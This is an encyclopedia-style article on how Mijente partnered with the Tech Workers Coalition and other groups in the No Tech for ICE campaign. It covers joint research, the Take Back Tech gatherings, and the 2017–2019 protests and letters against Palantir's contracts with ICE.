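# Mijente's alliances with the Tech Workers Coalition and other technology accountability groups

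## The organizations and why they joined forces

Mijente is a network of Latinx organizers in the United States. Since 2018 it has run No Tech for ICE, a campaign to make technology companies end their contracts with the federal agencies that enforce immigration law. Mijente pressures these companies from outside, and it has looked for partners who know the industry from within or who bring legal and technical knowledge. Its main partners are the Tech Workers Coalition (TWC), the Immigrant Defense Project and MediaJustice.

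The campaign concerns two agencies of the Department of Homeland Security that buy data and software from private firms. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests, detains and deports immigrants inside the country, and US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) polices the border. The campaign has pursued Palantir, a data analysis firm co-founded by the investor Peter Thiel, harder than any other company. Palantir started with seed money from the CIA, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Trump stirs apolitical Silicon Valley*.

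ICE has used Palantir's software since 2014 to search and connect records from many databases. *ICE's Top 10 Surveillance Technologies* (2026), the #NoTechForICE campaign's own summary, puts the current contract at up to $176.5 million, including more than $86 million that ICE has added since April 2025. Some of the new money pays for ImmigrationOS, a platform that draws on tax files, Social Security files and license plate cameras to rank people for deportation, and some pays for ELITE, an app that maps the likely homes of potential targets and gives each address a confidence score.

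*Corporate Targets for Tech Worker Activism Against ICE* (Levi, 2026) uses federal spending data to rank ICE's contractors, placing operators of deportation flights and private prisons near the top and Palantir about twelfth. The ranking is rough because Levi's total for Palantir, about $660 million, is several times the contract value that the campaign gives.

### The partners

Mijente began with a meeting on December 12 and 13, 2015, where close to 200 Latinx organizers discussed whether to build what they called a political home. Mijente (2025) gives "justice" as one of several meanings of the j in its name. The American Civil Liberties Union, introducing one of Mijente's organizers in *News & Commentary written by Ashley Del Villar*, described Mijente as a national membership organization for Latinx and Chicanx people that works both online and offline. Mijente lists local organizing,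 direct action and election work among its methods. Its co-founder Marisa Franco had earlier led a national campaign against deportations. Mijente could offer a joint campaign long practice in public protest and people with direct experience of immigration arrests.

Rachel Melendes and Matt Schaefer founded the Tech Workers Coalition (TWC) in 2014. Melendes had worked as a contractor in a technology firm's cafeteria, according to the coalition's *The Beginnings of TWC (excerpt from Against Tech Oligarchy)* (2026). In its early work, the group helped bus drivers and cafeteria staff on large tech campuses unionize. The idea, KQED reported, was that companies would take service workers more seriously if programmers stood beside them. When food service workers at Facebook were forming a union in 2017, office employees with ties to TWC handed out union material, signed union organizers onto the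 campus as their guests and went along on visits to workers' homes, according to Tarnoff's *The Making of the Tech Worker Movement*. One of these employees told Tarnoff that the campaign had taught practical skills, such as how to find points of leverage.

The Tech Workers Coalition (TWC) has no paid staff, and anyone who attends its meetings counts as a member. TWC says its members include labor and community organizers as well as employees. It could therefore offer Mijente contacts inside many companies, but it lacked the power that a union with a contract might have to commit a workforce to action. TWC also had its own reasons to care about immigration. In *Tech Workers Must Fight the Anti-Immigrant Crackdown and Escalating Authoritarianism* (2025), it argued that the industry depends on immigrants in warehouse and delivery jobs as well as on engineers with H-1B visas, which are temporary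 permits for skilled foreign workers, and that employers gain when native-born and foreign staff blame one another for layoffs. That statement came seven years after No Tech for ICE began, so it is better evidence of why TWC has stayed with the issue than of why it first got involved.

Lawyers and legal trainers make up much of the Immigrant Defense Project, which is almost thirty years old and works where criminal law meets immigration law. It runs a legal hotline, trains advocates and plans litigation in the federal appeals courts and the Supreme Court. The Immigrant Defense Project also counts among its achievements some of the first local policies against honoring ICE detainers, which are requests that a jail hold a person until ICE can collect them. This is close to the problem that led Mijente to the technology companies. With Mijente and the National Immigration Project, another legal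 group, it commissioned the research report *Who's Behind ICE?* Its staff on surveillance and technology left to form an independent organization, the Surveillance Resistance Lab, in January 2023, as they announced in *The Surveillance, Tech, & Immigration Policing Project has moved!*

Malkia Devich Cyril founded MediaJustice with Amy Sonnie and Jen Soriano in 2001 as a Black-led coalition against racist bias in the media. It later took up broadband access, hate speech on online platforms and police surveillance. Between 2009 and 2024 it built a network of more than 80 grassroots organizations. Few of Mijente's other partners could reach so many local groups outside the immigrant rights movement. Mijente and MediaJustice co-hosted the Take Back Tech gathering in Atlanta in April 2026 (Mendez, 2026).

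Coworker.org is more distantly connected. Its page for the Tech Workers Coalition documents a tie with that group but none with Mijente. Michelle Miller and Jess Kutch, who both came from the trade union movement, founded Coworker.org to give employees simple online tools for workplace campaigns. Miller told the Ford Foundation about a barista who wanted Starbucks to allow visible tattoos, and whose campaign drew 15,000 colleagues and won within two months. In 2019, a group of tech workers who had seen or suffered retaliation asked Coworker.org for a fund to support one another. This led to the Coworker Solidarity Fund, a legally separate body. In 2021 it paid 50 stipends totaling $130,000 to people organizing in the tech sector, who could spend the money on legal fees, among other things.

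### The protest at Palantir in January 2017

Tech workers protested against Palantir over immigration before Mijente's campaign existed. On January 18, 2017, two days before Donald Trump's first inauguration, the Tech Workers Coalition (TWC) held a demonstration outside the company's headquarters in Palo Alto. BuzzFeed News' *Palantir Tried To Placate Protesters With Free Philz Coffee* put the crowd at roughly 60, and The Christian Science Monitor put it at more than 60. The protesters included employees of Facebook and other technology companies, labor activists and Stanford students. It was the first protest TWC had organized without the help of other groups, according to The Verge's *Tech workers are protesting Palantir's involvement with immigration data*. Jason Prado, a Facebook engineer who helped to arrange it, had never led a protest before.

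Much of the industry's talk that winter was about a registry of Muslims, an idea raised during the election. More than 2,800 technology workers had pledged never to help build one, and Facebook, Google, IBM and Apple had then ruled out doing so. Prado and the other organizers thought that Palantir needed closer attention because it already worked for the immigration agencies. The Verge had reported on two of the systems involved. One was the Analytical Framework for Intelligence (AFI), which CBP uses to profile travelers and immigrants. ICE's deportation officers could also log into it. The other was FALCON, a database that Palantir was building for ICE under contracts worth about $34.7 million. It held people's immigration histories, family connections, and home and work addresses, and its users included the branch of ICE that raids workplaces.

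In its petition, TWC asked Palantir to stay out of mass deportations, to disclose how it would prevent abuse of AFI and FALCON, and to dismantle both if it could not show adequate safeguards. In a separate pledge, Stanford students and alumni committed not to work for the company, which recruited heavily from the university's computer science department. BuzzFeed News reported more than 75 names on the pledge the night before the protest. The Stanford Daily's *Protestors target Palantir for role in digital registries* (2017) reported over 100 signatures on the petition and named the organizer as "DoBetter Tech", after the website the protesters had made for the day.

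Palantir put out a table of free coffee. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, had already told Forbes that the company would refuse to build a Muslim registry, and its one-sentence reply to The Christian Science Monitor repeated the point. Neither statement addressed deportations, which Prado had singled out as the unresolved issue. None of the protesters who spoke to BuzzFeed News seemed to expect Palantir to meet their demands. They were trying out a method of pressing companies through their employees, whom Sophie Xie, a designer who worked on the website, called "one of the most powerful levers" for change inside a company. The Stanford pledge applied the same reasoning to people Palantir hoped to hire. The press reports of the day do not mention Mijente.

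### From sanctuary cities to software companies

Mijente came to focus on the same companies by investigating ICE arrests. Its organizers noticed that ICE was arresting people in sanctuary cities, where local rules limit cooperation between city employees and ICE, using information that still seemed to come from the city or county. Mijente says in *The Fight Against Big Tech's Impact on Deportations* that it traced the data to technology companies and third-party brokers, and started No Tech for ICE in response.

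Local rules can forbid police and jail staff to pass records to ICE, but they don't stop data brokers, companies that gather personal records from thousands of public and private sources, from selling ICE the same addresses, vehicle registrations and jail bookings. The broker LexisNexis holds records on more than 290 million US residents, according to #NoTechForICE, and ICE searched the company's files for people over 1.2 million times in one seven-month period in 2021. Mijente, which had fought for sanctuary policies city by city, found that another city ordinance would not close this gap and that it needed to target the companies themselves. #NoTechForICE lists organizing with tech workers and students among the campaign's methods, along with public education, direct action and demands on particular firms.

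Sources differ on who started No Tech for ICE. *Data Justice Stories* (2022), a collection of case studies, credits the digital rights group Fight for the Future with developing the campaign and adds that immigrant and racial justice groups now continue it. Mijente's account is better supported. The campaign's website presents the work as Mijente's, and Mijente organizer Cinthya Rodriguez wrote in *Trump's War on Immigrants Wouldn't Be Possible Without Big Tech* (2025) that the group built the campaign during the first Trump administration. Fight for the Future may well have run early petitions under the same slogan, which would explain the discrepancy.

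The audience for this work grew suddenly in the summer of 2018, when the Trump administration's practice of taking children from their parents at the border became a national scandal. Calls to abolish ICE entered mainstream politics that June. Employees who had never followed local immigration enforcement began asking what their companies sold to the agencies. The Nation's *How Tech Workers Are Fighting Back Against Collusion With ICE* covered a protest in which Microsoft staff wrote that "we refuse to be complicit". Microsoft maintained that it was not directly involved in ICE's enforcement operations. Many of these newcomers were reacting to events at the border, whereas Mijente had started from arrests in the interior.

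### Franco's appeal to tech workers

In 2018 Marisa Franco took Mijente's case against the companies to Burning Man, an arts festival in the Nevada desert that draws many people from Silicon Valley. Mijente put up a tall wooden cage and gave visitors free ice and fans with pictures of the chief executives of Palantir and Amazon, Alex Karp and Jeff Bezos. In *We Went to Burning Man to Tell Tech*, Franco wrote that the aim was to remind tech workers that they were complicit in ICE's abuses and had the power to stop them. She explained that both men were on the fans because Palantir's software was "mission critical" for ICE and ran on Amazon's servers, which made Amazon indirectly but materially responsible. Microsoft and Salesforce, she wrote, supplied more ordinary services such as email and customer support. Franco answered the companies' defense that they were neutral and the government's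 actions legal by pointing out that IBM had once sold punch card systems to Nazi Germany. She welcomed the employee petitions at Amazon, Microsoft and Salesforce but called them insufficient, and wanted every tech worker in the country to say "not in my name".

Google employees gave the clearest sign in 2018 that workers could sway a company. They objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon contract under which Google's artificial intelligence helped the military analyze drone footage. News of the contract leaked in March. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), a review of such campaigns, counts 3,000 signatures on the employees' open letter in April, while *Google Employees Push Back on Government Surveillance Contracts* (Hendrix, 2026) gives more than 4,000. About a dozen engineers resigned. In June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published a set of principles for its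 use of AI.

Even then, there was reason to doubt that employees at ICE's suppliers could repeat this result. Google earned most of its money from advertising and could lose one Pentagon project without much harm. Palantir relied more heavily on government contracts, which Rodriguez put at half its revenue as late as 2025. Google's own staff soon found that their victory was narrower than it had looked. In August 2018 they learned of a secret plan for a censored search engine in China, and two of them wrote that employees organizing against each new project "cannot be our only safeguard". By March 2025, as Rodriguez noted, Google had also removed from its 2018 principles a promise not to build technology likely to cause overall harm.

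An alliance between activists and employees also left open who would lead it. #NoTechForICE calls for a movement that "centers frontline communities", while TWC describes itself as worker-led. Miller said that Coworker.org's staff let workers decide what matters. Levi, writing for TWC's website in a personal capacity in 2026, held that the people in each workplace campaign know their own conditions best. Office employees had backed someone else's campaign before, when they helped Facebook's food service workers in 2017. But those workers were colleagues on the same campus, whereas Mijente's organizers came from outside the companies.

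## Shared research and the Take Back Tech meetings

### *Who's Behind ICE?*

Mijente based much of its early case against the technology companies on *Who's Behind ICE?*, a 2018 report it published with the Immigrant Defense Project and the National Immigration Project. Empower LLC, a research firm, completed the work on August 23. The press covered it two months later, including in Common Dreams' *Amazon, Microsoft, and Palantir Among Tech Giants Making Huge Profits* (2018). The three groups wrote in the introduction that they had commissioned Empower, but a credit line a few pages later lists the Ford Foundation as the client and the groups as the intended users, so Ford probably paid for research that the groups had asked for.

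Empower worked mostly from documents, including DHS's privacy assessments, federal contracts, spending data, lobbying filings and material from public records requests. It also used corporate websites, financial reports and videos of industry conferences. Its list of sources includes no interviews with people who worked for the contractors. Tech workers were an audience for this research but had no visible part in producing it.

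The researchers took an interest in Amazon because DHS was moving so many of its systems onto the company's servers. Amazon held 204 authorizations to keep data for federal agencies, compared with 150 for Microsoft and 27 for Google. DHS used Amazon's servers to back up its main biometric database, which held fingerprints, faces and other records for nearly 230 million identities. Empower also tracked officials who moved between government and tech companies. One was Mark Schwartz, who ran technology at the agency that handles visas and citizenship and moved its core systems to Amazon's cloud. He went to work for Amazon's cloud division in 2017.

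Some of the report's claims should be read with care. The $141.62 million that DHS budgeted for cloud services in 2019 was about 2 percent of its technology budget, not the 0.2 percent that Empower printed. Empower did warn that some systems ran in the cloud without a separately reported cost. In their introduction, the groups wrote that COPLINK, a program through which more than 5,100 police agencies share data, ran on Amazon's servers. Empower's own summary places it on a cloud in Arizona that belongs to a network of law enforcement agencies.

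The findings on Palantir are better supported, since they come largely from contracts and DHS's own descriptions. ICE had wasted about $60 million trying to replace a records system from 1987 before it hired Palantir in September 2014 under a $53.1 million contract. Palantir's replacement was Investigative Case Management (ICM), the software in which ICE's investigators store and link their records.

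DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment for ICE Investigative Case Management* (2016) explains how ICM works. An agent opens an electronic file for an investigation and attaches reports, evidence, and records on people, businesses or vehicles. The agent can link any of these to other cases, search other government databases from inside the program and add the results to the file. All ICM users can see a record unless someone restricts it, and its owner gets an alert when a colleague opens it. ICM also sends its data once a day to FALCON, Palantir's analysis tool, which looks for connections.

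The three groups asked cities to cancel their contracts with Palantir and with data brokers that serve ICE. They also asked technology company employees to keep speaking out against contracts with military, police and immigration agencies, and noted that workers at Google, Amazon and Microsoft had threatened to withhold their labor. The appeal did not name TWC or any other organization employees could join.

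### The 2017 operation against sponsors

In the spring of 2019, Mijente found a concrete example of ICM in use in the records of an ICE operation against sponsors, the relatives and other adults who take in children who crossed the border without a parent. Other groups, the American Immigration Council and several partners, had sued for the records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets the public demand government documents. Their suit was apparently the one Law360 lists as *American Immigration Council v. U.S. Immigration & Customs Enforcement et al*, which the Council filed in June 2018 and settled in May 2026.

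On April 29, The Intercept's *Documents Detail ICE Campaign to Prosecute Migrant Parents as Smugglers* (2019) described ICE's plan without mentioning Palantir. Mijente then spotted a discrepancy between the plan and Palantir's public statements. The Intercept credited the group with the discovery on May 2 in *Peter Thiel's Palantir Was Used to Bust Relatives of Migrant Children* (2019).

ICE had drawn up the plan in May 2017. Its officials reasoned that most children who arrived alone had relatives in the United States who had paid a smuggler, and that arresting those relatives would deter others. Homeland Security Investigations (HSI) is the ICE branch that mainly investigates cross-border crime, and Enforcement and Removal Operations (ERO) is the branch that detains and deports people. Under the plan, HSI's regional heads would form teams of HSI agents and ERO deportation officers to carry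 out the operation.

The plan recommended recording in ICM every first encounter with an unaccompanied child. If the case yielded enough information about the child's parents or other relatives, agents would send a linked case "via ICM" to the team in the relatives' area. The team would check databases, visit the home and question the adults, all within 72 hours of the first encounter. It could seek criminal charges against a sponsor and arrest "anybody encountered during the inquiry who is out of status", meaning anyone without legal permission to be in the country.

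By August 21, 2017, ICE had made 443 administrative arrests (for immigration violations) and 35 criminal arrests. Prosecutors had accepted 38 cases. Reporters from the investigative newsroom Reveal later searched more than 1,400 smuggling-related cases in federal court and found only one that clearly came from the operation, according to Truthout's *ICE's Human Smuggling Initiative Targeted Parents and Children*.

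That case began when a 16-year-old from Guatemala gave a Border Patrol officer his brother-in-law's address in Jacksonville, Florida. A week later, two HSI agents went to the house and arrested six other men for immigration violations. They found the brother-in-law, Miguel Pacheco-Lopez, in a Walmart. He had wired about $6,000 toward the boy's journey but denied hiring a smuggler. After four months in jail, he pleaded guilty to encouraging an illegal entry, and ICE eventually returned him to Guatemala.

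Nobody knows how many of the others ICE deported, because the agency did not track what happened to them. It is also unclear how many were related to a child, as Chavez (2019) acknowledged on Mijente's behalf in *Palantir Played Key Role in Arresting Families for Deportation, Document Shows*. The Jacksonville arrests suggest that a good number may simply have been in the house.

### Palantir's denial

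Palantir had told The New York Times that HSI and ERO had separate mandates and that "we do not work for E.R.O." It maintained this position after Mijente publicized the plan. In January 2020 the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which tracks complaints against companies, asked Palantir to answer several critical publications, including an essay by Jacinta González, who led No Tech for ICE. Palantir (2020) replied that HSI was its only customer within ICE, but conceded that HSI could arrest undocumented workers during workplace operations and transfer them to ERO. The centre published this response with a rejoinder from Mijente in *Palantir is allegedly enabling ICE's human rights violations against migrants*.

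Palantir gave its fullest denial that September in a letter to Amnesty International, writing that it had deliberately turned down work for ERO and CBP, that ERO did not use its software, and that ICM played no part in detention or deportation (Palantir, 2020). To show how little of HSI's work concerned immigration, it said that only 1,525 of HSI's 44,069 arrests in 2018 were of undocumented workers for civil violations at workplaces. Those figures would not capture an operation like the one in 2017, in which agents went to people's homes.

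Palantir was right that its contract was with HSI, and nothing in ICE's plan shows otherwise. But the plan makes it very hard to believe that Palantir's software served criminal investigations and stayed out of deportations, as the company wanted the public to infer. HSI and ERO worked in joint teams, those teams received cases through ICM, and immigration arrests outnumbered criminal ones by more than twelve to one.

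The plan is weaker evidence that ERO's own officers used ICM. The Intercept treated the plan as explicit on this point, but the passages it quoted put HSI's regional heads in charge of recording the children. An HSI agent on a joint team could have opened the case for everyone else. The plan also describes what ICE intended to do, and it left each regional head to decide how to record arrivals. Chavez went further than the plan does when writing that agents used Palantir's software throughout the operation.

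Better evidence on that point had been public since 2016. DHS stated in its privacy assessment that ERO managed some criminal cases in ICM and searched it for information on its civil immigration cases, which were kept in a different database. Some of the ICE attorneys with access to ICM represented the government in deportation proceedings. Palantir told Amnesty that DHS's assessments were "at best imprecise and sometimes inaccurate" and that it was trying to have them corrected. Vice's *Palantir Admits to Helping ICE Deport Immigrants* rejected this and argued that ERO officials' wide access to ICM had been clear since 2017. DHS seems more reliable here because it ran the system and wrote the assessment nearly three years before Mijente raised the issue, with no obvious reason to exaggerate ERO's access.

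Palantir's staff also helped ICE agents use its software. WNYC's *Data Company Directly Powers Immigration Raids in Workplace* quoted emails between the company and ICE agents. In one, a Palantir employee suggested that an agent try FALCON's mobile app because of a possible role in "an upcoming operation". In another, from April 2017, a support representative explained how to label data so that ICM could take in records of a seized cell phone. These emails don't prove that Palantir knew whom ICE would arrest, but they show its employees working close to field operations.

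In 2019, Palantir's main public defense was the distinction between HSI and ERO. Mijente used the plan to urge investors to avoid the company's expected stock offering and to ask its employees to stop building systems for ICE, and it later used the same evidence in street protests. The argument over HSI and ERO has since lost most of its practical importance. Axios' *Palantir's partnership with ICE deepens* (2025) reported from federal documents that ICE awarded Palantir $30 million in April 2025 for a new tool to support deportations.

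### Later research partners

Mijente later produced research with other groups, often for local use. It made a toolkit with Just Futures Law, a legal organization that supports immigrant organizers, and the immigrant rights clinic at the University of California, Irvine. The toolkit is for residents who want to find out what surveillance technology their city or town uses and how to oppose it through local policy. Mijente also worked with the Colorado Immigrant Rights Coalition on *Sabotaging Sanctuary*, which is about how data brokers give ICE access to information from Colorado's government agencies and jails. Both projects concerned the same gap in sanctuary rules that had led Mijente to start No Tech for ICE.

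### Take Back Tech in San Jose, 2019

The lawyers at Just Futures Law and the Irvine clinic presented their toolkit at Take Back Tech, a gathering that Mijente, MediaJustice and TWC convened in San Jose on July 27 and 28, 2019. In the program book, which Mijente published, the three groups jointly welcomed participants and described how they "came up with the idea to partner". This is direct evidence that Mijente and TWC organized something together rather than campaigning separately against the same companies.

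González gave a short talk on the first morning. Marisa Franco of Mijente, Steven Renderos of MediaJustice and Brooke Larson of TWC then discussed how, in MediaJustice's words, technology's place in daily life requires organizers to change their strategies. On the second morning, Meredith Whittaker of AI Now, a research institute that studies the social effects of artificial intelligence, spoke with the Media Mobilizing Project, a MediaJustice member group.

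Mijente and the Immigrant Defense Project turned *Who's Behind ICE?* into a workshop on the data ICE can collect and how communities can prepare for it. The Immigrant Defense Project ran a second workshop by itself on the new records created by city identity card and driver's license programs for undocumented people. Immigrant groups had won these programs, but companies could sell the records and ICE could access them.

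TWC was billed as a co-convener but led none of the 18 workshops listed in the book. Most of the workshops dealt with police surveillance, electronic ankle monitors or the algorithms that courts use to decide who stays in jail before trial. The closest to organizing inside technology companies was a session on corporate accountability, which included workers, users and shareholders among the groups with leverage. TWC's members may have done more in the open-ended discussions on the second day, for which the program sets no topics.

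The three groups thanked the Astraea Lesbian Foundation for Justice, the Algorithmic Justice League at MIT, the Community Resource Hub for Safety & Accountability, and the Ford Foundation for their support. Ford therefore backed both the 2018 research and the meeting where Mijente taught it to other organizers.

### Chicago in 2024 and Atlanta in 2026

The second meeting took place in Chicago five years after the first. MediaJustice (2024) counted close to 450 participants, from 136 US cities and four other countries, and 40 workshops. The third took place in Atlanta on April 17 to 19, 2026. In *Take Back Tech with Joy and Resistance*, Mendez (2026) put attendance at more than 550, with over 100 others on a waiting list, while MediaJustice reported "500+". A fund meant to make the event affordable helped nearly 200 people.

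Only Mijente and MediaJustice hosted these two meetings. They mention tech workers among the participants in their accounts but do not mention TWC, so its members may well have attended without the organization having a formal role. Neither host has explained why TWC stopped co-hosting. With no paid staff, TWC may have lacked the capacity to help run a conference for hundreds of people, but a disagreement or a change of priorities would fit the record just as well.

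Workers' organizing nevertheless took up more of the program after TWC was no longer listed as a host. On the opening panel in Chicago, Mohammad Khatami, a former Google worker, spoke for No Tech for Apartheid, a campaign against technology contracts with Israel. He said that companies use new technologies on their own workers first, and that protests at Google had grown within a few months from one person standing up to whole groups disrupting company conferences. Google had fired many of the participants. A workshop the next day covered Amazon's control over its workers.

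At least two workshops in Atlanta focused on tech workers' power. One, "Building Tech Worker Power Against Technofascism", ranged "from Gaza to Minneapolis", and another, on the last day, was about building worker power against what the organizers call the tech oligarchy. A further session taught what organizers call an inside/outside game, in which a company's employees and outsiders pressure it at the same time. Participants could also attend strategy sessions for No Tech for ICE and for Purge Palantir, a newer campaign by many groups. Palestine had become a major theme by then, partly because some companies sell to both the Israeli government and ICE.

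The older research partnerships continued at these meetings in altered form. In Chicago, González shared a panel on borders with Mizue Aizeki, founder of the Surveillance Resistance Lab, which former Immigrant Defense Project staff had set up. González also presented a new study by Mijente and Just Futures Law on how the government uses artificial intelligence in decisions about immigrants. The Atlanta meeting again included a workshop called "Who's Behind ICE", eight years after the original report.

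González changed employers between the two meetings. In Chicago she was Mijente's policy director and led No Tech for ICE, its technology campaign. By April 2026 she had moved to MediaJustice, Mijente's closest partner, as head of programs, a title that Mijente also used for her. In that role she led the opening session with the writer Naomi Klein.

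## Joint letters and protests against Palantir

### The letter of July 31, 2018

Mijente and TWC signed the same letter to Palantir a year before they hosted Take Back Tech in San Jose. Dozens of protesters took the letter to the company's headquarters in Palo Alto on July 31, 2018, and BuzzFeed News' *Activists Are Asking Palantir's CEO To Cancel The Company's Contract With ICE* printed the full text. The fourteen signatories included several labor groups, among them the South Bay Labor Council and Fight for $15, which campaigns for higher pay in low-wage jobs. Movimiento Cosecha, an immigrant rights group, also signed. It had called that day's nationwide protests against companies, schools and local governments with ties to ICE.

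The groups asked Palantir to cancel its contract with ICE, addressing the chief executive, Alex Karp, and the employees separately. They reminded Karp that he had turned down business on ethical grounds before, and asked him to give up revenue again. They asked employees to press for the cancellation from inside the company, as workers at Amazon, Microsoft and Salesforce had begun to do. Amazon's workers were the closest example, because Palantir kept its data on Amazon's servers. The groups also wrote that immigration officials had been separating families for years before the scandal at the border, and that Palantir's software had helped them do it more efficiently.

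The protesters read the letter aloud and knocked. Palantir's staff kept the door shut and would not take the letter, so the group left it taped up outside. No Palantir employees joined them.

The letter shows that Mijente and TWC agreed on a demand and on appealing to management and staff at the same time. It is weaker evidence of a working partnership, because it doesn't indicate who drafted it or how much work each of the fourteen groups did.

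### Leaflets and GitHub issues in May 2019

By the following spring, the two groups were dividing the work. Mijente had just publicized evidence that ICE planned to use Palantir's software in its 2017 operation against the sponsors of migrant children. TWC members then put this material where Palantir's programmers would come across it.

They chose GitHub, a Microsoft-owned website where programmers publish code and work on it together. Palantir keeps open-source software there, which anyone can read and reuse. On a public project, anyone with an account can normally open an "issue", a public note that usually reports a bug or requests a feature. The people who maintain the project then have to decide whether to answer it, act on it or close it.

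On May 11, 2019, TWC activists began filling Palantir's GitHub page with issues about the government's use of its technology against immigrants and unaccompanied children. According to The Guardian's *Tech workers protest data mining firm Palantir for role in immigrant arrests* (2019), they meant it as the online equivalent of handing flyers to employees. Noah Gordon, a New York tech worker who took part, said that as many as 40 people had posted. He called GitHub "a space we all share" and argued that if Palantir profited from the work of open-source programmers, they should have a say in its choice of customers. The tactic was fairly new, though Microsoft employees had used GitHub a month earlier to support tech workers in China who were discussing labor violations there.

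The activists told The Guardian that Palantir quickly deleted many of the issues and blocked them from commenting on its code. The company did not respond to the newspaper's questions.

Both groups also handed out printed leaflets. They had spent several weeks outside Palantir's offices in New York, Washington and Palo Alto, and on Monday, May 13, they went to all three. In The Guardian's *Palantir has no place at Berkeley* (2019), Marisa Franco of Mijente wrote that Stanford students handed out leaflets that month as Palantir's employees arrived for breakfast.

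The GitHub protest shows more clearly than any other episode what each partner contributed. Mijente could explain what was in ICE's records, and the Tech Workers Coalition had members who knew how programmers spend their workday. But the protest was small, and neither group reported that it led a Palantir employee to come forward.

### The Berkeley privacy conference

At the end of May, Mijente published an open letter, *Scholars Tell UC Berkeley Cut Ties With Palantir* (2019), in which academics objected to Palantir's sponsorship of that year's Privacy Law Scholars Conference, which opened in Berkeley on May 30. Palantir had sponsored the annual meeting of researchers since 2011. Franco counted more than 140 signatures when the letter came out. *Issue 49* of the Tech Workers Coalition's newsletter reported over 300 by the end of the conference week.

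The organizers refused to drop Palantir as a sponsor. They argued that sponsors had no influence over the speakers or the content, and they invited the critics to debate Palantir's representatives. In a separate email to attendees, they said the conference had been losing sponsors and implied that Palantir's money helped keep fees low. Franco pointed out that two of the organizers, Chris Hoofnagle and Dan Solove, sat on Palantir's advisory board on privacy and civil liberties. TWC raised the same conflict of interest in its newsletter. It also argued that sponsorship improved Palantir's image even if the company had no influence over the program, which was a reasonable answer to the organizers' main defense.

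The refusal lasted about a week. On June 5, Bloomberg Law's *Palantir Dropped by Berkeley Privacy Conference After Complaints* (2019) reported that the organizers had cut financial ties with Palantir, and Hoofnagle cited serious opposition from people who had attended. According to BloombergQuint's *Palantir Dropped by Berkeley Privacy Conference After Complaints*, the organizers still praised Palantir for its hands-off approach to the content but suggested that its mere presence had become a problem.

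The letter probably worked so quickly because it came from scholars the conference needed as speakers and guests. Palantir lost some respectability among privacy experts but no revenue. TWC credited Mijente with the letter and said it followed actions by TWC volunteers and Stanford students, so this was mostly Mijente's success.

### The Bay Area coalition and the cafeteria blockade

That summer both groups joined the Coalition to Close the Concentration Camps Bay Area, named after a term that activists and some politicians were using for migrant detention centers. Liza Mamedov-Turchinsky, a Berkeley student, was the main organizer of its July 12 protest at Palantir and put it together in two weeks. Liberation News' *Hundreds join united action in Palo Alto, Calif., to shut down Palantir* listed Mijente and TWC's Bay Area branch among the co-sponsors, along with socialist, Palestinian and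 Jewish groups. Mamedov-Turchinsky estimated the crowd at about 600, while CBS News' *Anti-ICE Protesters Block Access to Palo Alto Software Company* reported about 300.

In August the coalition began seven weeks of leafleting, social media campaigns and rallies. At one rally, on August 16, protesters blocked the entrance to Palantir's cafeteria in Palo Alto. The date comes from a photo caption in Chan (2019), *Protesters blocked Palantir's cafeteria to pressure the $20 billion big data company*. The reporter took the photographs while covering the blockade, and the story was published a few hours later. A repost of Business Insider's *Protesters Block Palantir's Cafeteria To Pressure Big Data Company* (2019) is mistakenly dated August 9.

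About 70 people took part. Jacinta González of Mijente told Chan that she hoped investors would take note, as Palantir seemed to be preparing to go public. Cristina Muñoz of the Tech Workers Coalition said that her own family could have been stopped at the border forty or fifty years earlier.

The blockade does not seem to have reached many employees. Chan saw few near the protest, and the cafeteria looked mostly empty. The coalition had spent a week handing out flyers that suggested how staff could talk to their managers about ICE, and these probably reached more employees.

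### Letters from Palantir's staff and the contract renewal

More than 200 Palantir employees had already signed a letter to Karp in 2018 about the company's work for ICE. *The war inside Palantir* (Dwoskin and MacMillan, 2019) attributes this account to three people familiar with the letter. Karp refused to end the work and defended it at a company meeting. *Purge Palantir*, by the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organization, lists a later petition that 60 employees signed in August 2019.

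It is hard to tell whether the activists had anything to do with these letters. The larger one dates from 2018, the same year as the appeal that protesters taped to the door. But the family separations and the employee petitions at Google, Amazon and Microsoft also happened that year, and any of these could have moved Palantir's staff to write. The Tech Workers Coalition learned of the letters from the press. *Issue 52* of its newsletter praised the signers, offered them solidarity and accused Palantir's managers of lying to their workers about ICE.

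The protesters who blocked the cafeteria on August 16 were demanding an end to a contract that ICE had already approved for renewal. ICE approved the renewal for ICM, Palantir's case management software, on July 22, 2019, as The Mercury News' *ICE Renews Controversial Palantir Software Contract* (2019) reported from a government document in late August. ICE's reasons show how hard it would have been to replace Palantir. ICE said that only Palantir could maintain the software and that the contracting officer had found no comparable product.

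ICE blacked out the price, but anyone could read it by selecting the hidden text in the PDF. It was $49,874,018.14 over three years, including about $4 million for improvements. This is the best figure for the renewal because it comes from ICE's own paperwork, though the amount ICE approved may differ from what it later paid. *The war inside Palantir* reports that Karp renewed an ICE contract worth up to $42 million. That may well be a different contract, because the article places the renewal after the 2018 staff letter, and BuzzFeed News reported in July 2018 that a $39 million Palantir contract with ICE had just expired.

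The coalition responded within days. The Coalition to Close the Concentration Camps Bay Area's *Emergency Mass Mobilization* (2019) called the renewal a "slap in the face" of affected families and urged supporters to protest at Palantir's headquarters on August 23. TWC advertised the protest in its newsletter. The coalition also opposed Palantir's FALCON software contract, which would expire in November unless ICE extended it.

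### The protests of September 13 and the student pledge

On September 13, 2019, more than a hundred activists protested at Palantir's offices in Palo Alto and New York. Mijente helped organize both protests, according to VICE's *How Workers Are Fighting Back Against Big Tech* (2019). Karp had defended the ICE contracts in The Washington Post a week earlier. In New York, Jews for Racial & Economic Justice appealed to Karp, who is Jewish, before the high holidays. One of its speakers asked how many lives IBM's workers could have saved by refusing to help Nazi Germany count its Jews. Franco had also put this comparison to tech workers in 2018. In Palo Alto, protesters set up barbed wire outside the offices and marched to one of Karp's houses. They brought a petition with 140,000 signatures, according to Media Alliance's *Close The Camps at Palantir 9/13*.

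Mijente also tried to reach Palantir's potential recruits. It took a pledge like the Stanford students' 2017 pledge to many more campuses, asking students to refuse jobs at Palantir as long as the company worked for ICE. More than 1,200 students at 17 colleges had signed by September 2019. #NoTechforICE's *Students vs ICE* later gave a total of more than 3,000 students at over 35 campuses.

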